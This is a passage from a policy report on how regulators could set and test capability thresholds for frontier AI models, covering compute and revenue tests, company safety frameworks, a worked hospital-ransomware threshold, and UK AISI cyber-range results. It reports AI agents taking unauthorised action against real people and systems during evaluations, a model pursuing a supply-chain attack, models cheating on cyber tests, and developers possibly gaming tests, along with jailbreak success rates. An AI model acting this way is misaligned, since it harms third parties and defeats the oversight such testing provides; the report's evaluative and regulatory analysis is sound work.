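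A revenue test can also be a poor guide to a company's size, because an AI laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells much. A draft federal bill in June 2026 set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version its sponsors introduced in July lowered that threshold and added a test of AI spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, argued that basing coverage on research and development spending would spare start-ups, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

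Scores on public benchmarks come closer to what the regulator wants to know. Anyone with access to a model can run the tests, and Epoch searched public leaderboards to find large models from lesser-known developers. A regulator could search the same way for companies that had failed to notify it. But outsiders usually get access only at release, which is too late for an open-weight model. Before then, the regulator would depend on the developer's own scores, and a developer could keep those low by testing the model without tools or with little running time. A general benchmark might also miss a specialist like Wren. *Recital 111* on the AI Act Service Desk, a Commission website, calls for benchmarks to supplement the EU's compute threshold, but the Commission had not adopted any when it issued its guidelines in July 2025.

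The last option is self-declaration, which requires any developer to tell the regulator if its own tests suggest that a model is near the capability threshold. Of the four options, only this one could reliably cover Wren before release, because it doesn't depend on the size of the model or the company. It is also the easiest to evade, since a developer who never tests for hacking has nothing to declare. Even a conscientious company has a reason to read an ambiguous result as a low one, as Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggested. A duty to declare would therefore need a minimum set of tests for every developer, penalties for skipping them, and protection for employees who report skipped tests.

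### The definitions in current law

The main laws and bills rely on compute, and the American ones add tests of company size.

| Rule | What it covers | What that triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or one that qualifies by its capabilities or by Commission decision | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
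| SB 53, frontier developer, in force | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on the model by the time of release; incident reports |
| SB 53, large frontier developer, in force | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also a public safety framework, risk assessments in the report, and summaries of internal risks for the state |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer, proposed | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on the model by the time of release; incident reports |
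| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer, proposed | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Also a public safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer, proposed | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent body, with a report at least every six months |

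None of these rules requires a public body's approval before release.

The EU still presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reflects amendments up to 27 July 2026. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met or will meet this threshold, which can be before training ends. The company can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is much weaker than the most advanced ones, but it must support this with evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. An approval regime would need the same rule when deciding which models to test, since otherwise a developer could avoid the test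 by promising good filters.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It therefore has what this report earlier called a power to stop a release. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

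California's revenue test applies on top of its compute test, so it narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties. A rich company with a small model has no duties under SB 53, however dangerous the model is. The legislature acknowledged in the law itself that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law. It adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

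The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would apply California's compute threshold nationwide. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill's spending test only partly solves the problem of laboratories funded by investors rather than revenue, because a developer must also meet the revenue test to leave the lowest tier. A developer that spent $10 billion and earned almost nothing would stay in that tier.

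Under the bill's registration rule, which is a little like a licence, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody would judge the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a stronger power in a separate section. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, which the Secretary could renew only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

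### What a compute screen misses

Ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order of capability, even at the top of the field. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In a two-stage regime, this error is harmless as long as all three models get tested. The error is serious when a capable model stays below the compute threshold, and developers can make such a model in at least three ways.

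A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It then uses a trillion-parameter model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, to write 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, and trains the small model on them. Writing the solutions takes roughly 2 × 10²² operations, which count toward the small model's total if the company keeps the data private. That raises the total by about 1%, leaving it below a fifth of the EU's threshold, although the small model may have learned a good deal from a model far above that threshold.

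SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used in a model's original training run and any later training, but neither mentions the compute used to train a teacher model. If they included it, a frontier model's 3 × 10²⁶ operations would count toward the total for every minor chatbot trained on a few thousand of its answers, and the testers would have to examine every such chatbot.

Further training is a second way to make a model more capable with little extra compute. All three rules include it in the total, but it may add little compared with the first training run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then uses another 5% to train it to break into networks, the total is 9.45 × 10²⁴, still under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by further training DeepSeek-V3. Neither model appears on Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵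 operations.

The gap is wider when a different company does the further training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company could download an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, use another 10²⁴ to train it specifically for hacking, and stay well under that limit. SB 53 has a similar gap because it covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, the full 10²⁶ operations themselves.

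The EU treats all later versions of a model as the same model, even when the original developer makes the changes. That makes sense for continuing duties such as risk assessment, but an approval regime that copied this definition might test a model once, find it harmless, and never test the improved version released six months later. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by requiring a new public report when a model is substantially modified, and an approval law could require a new test at the same point.

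The third way is to spend more computation when the model runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and none of the three compute tests counts this computation. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. It also declined to estimate the training compute of several larger reasoning models from their scores, because the extra computation at run time makes scores a poor guide to training compute.

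Users can add run-time computation by trying again. If a model breaks into a network once in 20 attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about an even chance of getting in within 14 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. The model's training compute doesn't change. Real attempts are not fully independent, and defenders may notice the early failures, so the real chances are lower. But nobody can know before release how much run-time computation users will use, so a screen can't measure it.

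All of this supports using compute as one trigger among several. A legislature could require a test if a model exceeds the compute line, if its developer's own minimum tests give a worrying result, or if the regulator designates it. The EU already has a version of the last trigger, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But the Commission could use this power against Wren only if it knew about Wren. If the firm planned to publish the weights, the regulator would need to know before release, and of these triggers, only the firm's duty to test the model and declare the result is likely to give it that notice.

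## Writing a capability threshold

A developer can declare that its model is near the capability threshold only if the threshold specifies what to measure. A phrase like "dangerous hacking ability" is too vague for this. A score on whatever test is available is specific enough, but nobody can say why that score matters. Drafters can avoid both problems by starting from a harm and working back to a test result.

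### From a harm to a test

The choice of harm largely determines which thresholds exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be one that tests can track, that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July concentrates on catastrophes such as the destabilisation of global systems, and it has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi calls that omission odd but accepts that one can argue cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. A government might set thresholds for much smaller harms, because voters will hold it responsible for closed hospitals as well as for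 pandemics.

Analysts then list everything an attacker has to get right to cause the harm. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues give the stages as ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They suggest asking separate assessors about each stage, which makes it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate.

The next step is to find the stage that stops most attackers today, since help with other stages changes little. A gang that can already buy stolen passwords but doesn't know what to do after logging in gains little from a model that writes perfect phishing emails. The threshold should describe the ability that would remove the obstacle. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, for example, applies to AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would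 no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths.

The last step is to turn the ability into a test result. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests kept changing. It now relies on a reasoned argument about whether a model has reached the threshold. That may work for a company's own policy, but a law that forbids release above a threshold needs a result that the developer and the regulator can both check.

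### A cyber threshold from start to finish

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a government wants to limit ransomware attacks that close hospitals. In a typical attack, a gang buys a stolen staff password, logs in, takes over the servers that run the hospital's network, encrypts them and demands a ransom. The hospital closes if it can't restore its systems from backups. Passwords and encryption software are easy to buy, but taking over the network takes a skilled intruder several days, and few gangs have one.

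The dangerous ability is therefore taking over a defended network, starting from one ordinary login, without a skilled person directing the work. Testers can measure it by giving the model ten attempts at taking over a simulated defended network.

Analysts set the pass mark by starting with the present level of harm. Skilled gangs make 200 attempts a year, one in 20 closes a hospital, and each closure costs $50 million. The expected harm is 200 × 1/20 × $50 million, or $500 million a year. The government decides that no single model may add more than $250 million to that.

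A capable model would let unskilled gangs join in, and the analysts expect 1,000 extra attempts a year. They assume that the model succeeds one-tenth as often against real networks as in the test, because real defenders notice and respond. They also assume that one takeover in ten closes a hospital. If *s* is the model's success rate in the test, then:

added harm per year = 1,000 × *s* × 1/10 × 1/10 × $50 million = *s* × $500 million

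The added harm reaches $250 million when *s* is 0.5, the five-out-of-ten threshold in the law that applied to Heron and Wren. Heron, with one success in 20, would add $25 million of harm a year, and Wren, with eight in ten, would add $400 million.

Cost also affects how many gangs try. At the threshold, one attempt in 200 closes a hospital. If a closure brings in a $2 million ransom, an average attempt is worth $10,000 to the gang. The attack is very profitable if the model needs $1,000 of computing per attempt, but at $20,000 the gang loses money, and most of the 1,000 extra attempts would never happen. So the threshold should include a budget, such as five successes in ten attempts at no more than $10,000 each.

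The calculation is weakest where it relies on three guesses: the number of extra attempts, the drop from the test to real networks, and the share of takeovers that close a hospital. If each is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 27. A model that passes five times out of ten could then add anything from about $9 million to $6.75 billion a year. The pass mark that matches the government's limit could be as low as one success in 54 attempts, or so high that no model could reach it.

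### What a risk threshold can settle

The government's limit of $250 million is a risk threshold, and choosing it is hard even before anyone estimates a probability. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator must first decide which harms count, over what period and where. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit ransomware but leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

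The regulator must also track the total harm its limits allow. American rules for rocket launches once limited the risk from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million. A regulator that allows $250 million of added harm from each of four kinds of attack allows $1 billion in total.

Other industries offer no standard figure for acceptable risk. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

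An estimate this uncertain can show that a proposed threshold is probably wrong by a factor of 100, or that the cyber threshold allows far more harm than the biological one, but not whether the pass mark should be four out of ten or six. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so that someone who knows more about ransomware gangs can correct them. Choosing the final pass mark also requires expert judgement. In the hospital example, experts might support five out of ten because a gang could rely on a model with that score in place of the intruder it lacks.

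Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the estimated risk, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability brings large benefits. They also suggest using risk estimates as a second check on individual decisions. A high estimate could require more tests or a notice to the regulator without automatically blocking the release.

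A public body could probably make better estimates than a company could alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weak points in society's defences. A police or intelligence agency could refine the estimate of 1,000 extra attempts, for example.

### The thresholds companies use

The three best-known company policies cover much the same dangers, but differ in how they word the thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. In the table, "uplift" means the extra help a model gives an attacker. The numbered security levels come from a scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights.

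| Company and threshold | Operative words | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | | |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a threat without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
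| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Uplift that creates a risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Proportionate safeguards; a review of the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same, plus a safety case; security level 2+ recommended |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Filters, access controls, continued attack testing and security |
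| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| **Cyber** | | |
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or novel attacks from a high-level goal | A halt to development, as for biology |
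| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm | A safety case before release; security level 2+ recommended |
| Anthropic | No threshold | |
| **AI research** | | |
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | "fully automated AI R&D" | A halt to development, as for biology |
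| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google | The same, with security level 4 recommended |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replaces all its researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, close internal monitoring, outside review of risk reports |

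None of these thresholds includes a pass mark for a test. Google DeepMind's wording is close to a risk threshold, and testers still have to work out what to measure to assess "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes something testers can observe, though they would have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, criticised the cyber thresholds most and objected that the policy did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the framework for depending on the company's own judgement.

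Thresholds for AI research are the hardest to write because they involve a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded the case in which AI progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without AI's help, because Anthropic wants to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

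### Which thresholds models have reached

The clearest declaration so far concerns hacking. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High cyber level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them.

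The framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and critics noted in 2025 that it hadn't yet worked out what those would be. OpenAI later halted only part of its development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models, which also followed a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, and much of the work on Astra stopped until it could move to more secure systems. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even when that considerably disrupts its work. But OpenAI was still writing the safeguards that its threshold required, and it alone judged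 when they were good enough.

The companies have often acted on biological risks before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold, according to the news site gentic.news. In 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections against both. In its August 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic acted as though its models had crossed the lower threshold, according to a report on the trading platform Webull. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High level for biology. By November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included tests for the Critical biological level and for the High level of AI self-improvement.

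Anthropic has not declared that its models have reached its AI-research threshold, but it has become less sure that they haven't. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold then in force, but added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and too subjective. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high to be told apart. Google DeepMind's framework lists no models that have reached its levels. Under that framework, the company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

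### Absolute ability or added help

A threshold can describe what a model can do by itself or how much it adds to what people could already do. OpenAI's Critical cyber level is mostly the first kind, so testers can run the model and see whether it breaks into systems. OpenAI's High biological level is about added help, so testers would ideally compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. That takes longer, but it avoids counting a model as dangerous for repeating textbook information.

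A threshold based on how much help a model adds needs a baseline, and the companies mostly use a fixed one. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

The alternative is to compare each model with whatever is available on the day of its release. The argument for this is that if anyone can download a model that already gives criminals the same help, holding back a second one achieves little and deprives everyone else of its benefits. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

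A limit set relative to the best existing model loosens as new releases raise the baseline. Suppose a rule allows each new model to help attackers up to 20% more than the best existing one, and ten models in a row each add 10%. Every model passes, but the last gives attackers about 2.6 times as much help as the model before the series. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could each behave recklessly, partly because they expect the others to. They also recommend stating added risk in absolute amounts, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

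A fixed baseline is better for deciding which models need approval. The regulator can still consider rival models when it decides whether to allow the release, much as Google DeepMind does when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. As another precaution, Anthropic's policy says that if the company relies heavily on the argument that other models are just as risky, it must still report the absolute risk, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

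### One threshold or several

A single threshold is easier to explain, and it gives the two sides only one thing to dispute. But it leaves a regulator very little time if a model goes from well below the threshold to well above it in one generation. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

A warning level also helps when evidence is weak. If testers must show that a model has crossed a threshold, those using poor tests will tend to conclude that it hasn't. According to gentic.news, the current biological thresholds have this bias. A lower level that triggers lighter precautions lets a regulator act on suspicion. In the hospital example, two successes out of ten could trigger a longer test and a new test of every later version, while five would still trigger the approval requirement.

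But each extra threshold needs its own justification and test, and the lines between levels can be arbitrary. In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level in advance because, it said, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Two thresholds for each danger, one that triggers a warning and one that triggers the approval requirement, would give most of the benefit without many more disputes.

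### Published or secret

The companies publish their thresholds, while the US government classified its cyber threshold in 2026. One argument for secrecy is that a developer that knows the test could train its model to fail it while keeping the underlying ability. Publication could also help attackers. A precise biological threshold shows which step experts consider hardest, and the reasoning behind a cyber threshold might reveal what intelligence agencies know about criminal groups or weaknesses in the power grid.

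Secrecy makes the rule much harder to follow. Wren's maker can't report that its model is near a threshold it has never seen, and a larger company can't plan its safeguards or its release date. Outsiders can't check whether officials applied the same threshold to companies they like and companies they don't, and such favoritism is the main fear of those who oppose any approval regime. In the United States, a secret standard would also be hard to reconcile with the clear standards that Mark and Scher expect courts to demand.

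Most worries about gaming concern the test, and exam boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A regulator could publish the ability, the success rate and the budget, keep the simulated networks secret, and release practice versions so that developers could test their own models. It might have to withhold more for biology. In that case it could follow Anthropic, which discloses each redaction in its risk reports and plans to let outside reviewers read nearly everything. A court or a legislative committee with security clearance could review the withheld parts of the regulator's threshold.

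### The model alone or with its safeguards

If the threshold applies to the model with its safeguards on, a well-protected model may never need approval. This rewards developers for building good safeguards and comes closer to measuring what the public will face. If the threshold applies to the model alone, careful and careless developers face the same requirement, at least until the regulator examines their safeguards.

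Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, and people can remove them deliberately. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company did not notice for eleven months, as rud.is reports. A regulator that had tested only the filtered model would not have learned what those contractors could get from it without the filters. Google DeepMind warns that people who obtain a model's weights may be able to remove any protection trained into it, and publishing the weights gives everyone that chance.

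For these reasons, the capability threshold should apply to the model without its safeguards. A company with excellent filters would still need approval but could expect to get it quickly.

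## Testing a model against the threshold

To test a model without its safeguards, an institute needs a version that the developer doesn't offer to customers. Only the developer can supply it, so the two first have to agree on access.

### Access and confidentiality

To measure hacking ability, testers need the model that the developer plans to release, several weeks before the release date and with its filters and trained refusals turned off. They need to connect it to their own tools and let it run for days. To test the safeguards, they also need the version with these protections on, and accounts that the developer won't suspend when they attack it.

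UK AISI has had much of this access by agreement with developers. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Anthropic gave it two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the cyber safeguards off, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But a developer can refuse, or hand over the model too late for a proper test.

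The developer needs to protect an unreleased model because it is commercially valuable and because a thief who copied it without its safeguards could do serious harm with it. The testers need to hide their tasks from the developer, which is difficult when the model runs on the developer's servers and every command passes through them. An access agreement can bar the developer from reading or training on records of these commands, but the testers would struggle to check that the developer complied.

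Testers must also keep the model from acting outside the test. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during other testers' security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A law that sends every strong model to a public tester should therefore also set security standards for the tester.

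### From tasks to a report

The easiest cyber tasks to run are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers can run hundreds of them, but each one tests a single skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. As Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and left out the monitoring that real defenders do. A range is also much closer to the hospital threshold, which describes taking over a defended network.

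The testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They choose its instructions, its tools and its budget of tokens for reading and writing. A small budget can lead them to underestimate the model. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the testers capped each task at 2.5 million tokens so that they could compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and all six on every attempt without it.

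The testing budget should depend on what an attacker would pay. The hospital example allowed $10,000 per attempt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's recent cost, that would buy more than four billion tokens, roughly 40 times the budget UK AISI used for its network tests in April 2026. A regulator that adopted such a threshold would have to test with far more computing than UK AISI used, or explain why more wouldn't help.

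Testers then repeat each task, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. They should decide in advance how many runs to do, or at least write down a rule for stopping. Otherwise, a tester under pressure could stop when the results are convenient. UK AISI has released a tool that repeats each test until its result is precise enough.

Evaluators can interpret a model's score by comparing it with human experts' performance. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It used these times to calculate, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It has the least timing data for the six tasks that take eight hours or more, which matter most when testing a strong model.

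Testers assess safeguards separately, on the protected version of the model. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Account monitoring might catch them first, so testers need to attack the whole system and record how much time and skill the attack takes. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

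Before writing the report, somebody has to read the record of what the model did. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test can get full marks without the skill the test is meant to measure. The report should therefore explain how the model succeeded and give the exact model version, the budget, the number of runs, the state of the safeguards and any faults in the set-up, so that the regulator can judge how far to rely on the score.

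### UK AISI's simulated company networks

The institute's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit.

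The network was small and weakly defended, and the model already had access to it. No one was actively defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

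UK AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, a network with no deliberate way in. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit its own route through a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and has three separately administered parts, for corporate computers, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automatic protection on individual computers. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The model starts on an attacker's machine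 that can reach the network but has no login. To succeed, it must recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part, which gives it control of the Windows systems there. The testers told the model only this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
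| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the computing infrastructure ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, since that level includes carrying out novel attacks when given a high-level goal.

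The institute published these results on 1 December 2026, with a long list of limits. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the results don't apply to the models with their cyber safeguards on. The network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Its software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the testers had turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. They had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine.

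### What the result means for a defended company

Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model can navigate a carefully built, unmonitored network on its own. It doesn't show whether the model could do so before someone noticed. The median run lasts 15 hours, which is plenty of time for a security team that checks its alerts overnight, but much less help to a company that leaves weekend alerts until Monday.

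Because of the router mistake, the test didn't measure how well the models break in from outside. This matters less for the hospital threshold, which concerns only what happens after a login. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Real companies also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Most are larger and use cloud services, which gives an intruder more ways in but also more to navigate. The NCSC, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

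The most important number in the hospital calculation is the assumed tenfold drop in success from the test to real networks. Nobody can check that assumption on a range without defenders, such as Zero Energy. UK AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which a regulator with a cyber threshold would badly need.

### How much a failure proves

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but UK AISI noted that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even with perfect elicitation, a model that can do a task may fail it a few times in a row by chance.

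Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails every run, the upper bound on its true success rate is about 26% after 10 runs and about 10% after 30. A model with a true success rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, though this estimate is slightly too high for small tests. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 runs, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

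In the hospital example, the added harm was the success rate times $500 million a year. Ten failures in ten runs are therefore compatible with up to about $130 million of added harm a year, and 30 failures in 30 runs with a little under $50 million. Both are well below the government's $250 million limit, so ten failures would be enough for that threshold. Ten failures would be nearly useless for a danger so severe that even a 2% success rate is unacceptable, because a model with that rate would fail all ten runs 82% of the time.

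The same method gives a lower bound on the success rate when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78%, so it would almost certainly pass a five-out-of-ten threshold on this network.

Repeating a test on one network can't show how a model would do on others. Thirty runs can all fail because of the same odd piece of software, as Mythos Preview's attempts on Cooling Tower suggest, and the next network may not have it. Another 30 runs would cost about $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, while a new network might take another five months to build. Even so, a regulator would usually learn more from a few runs on each of several networks than from many runs on one.

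### Safety margins

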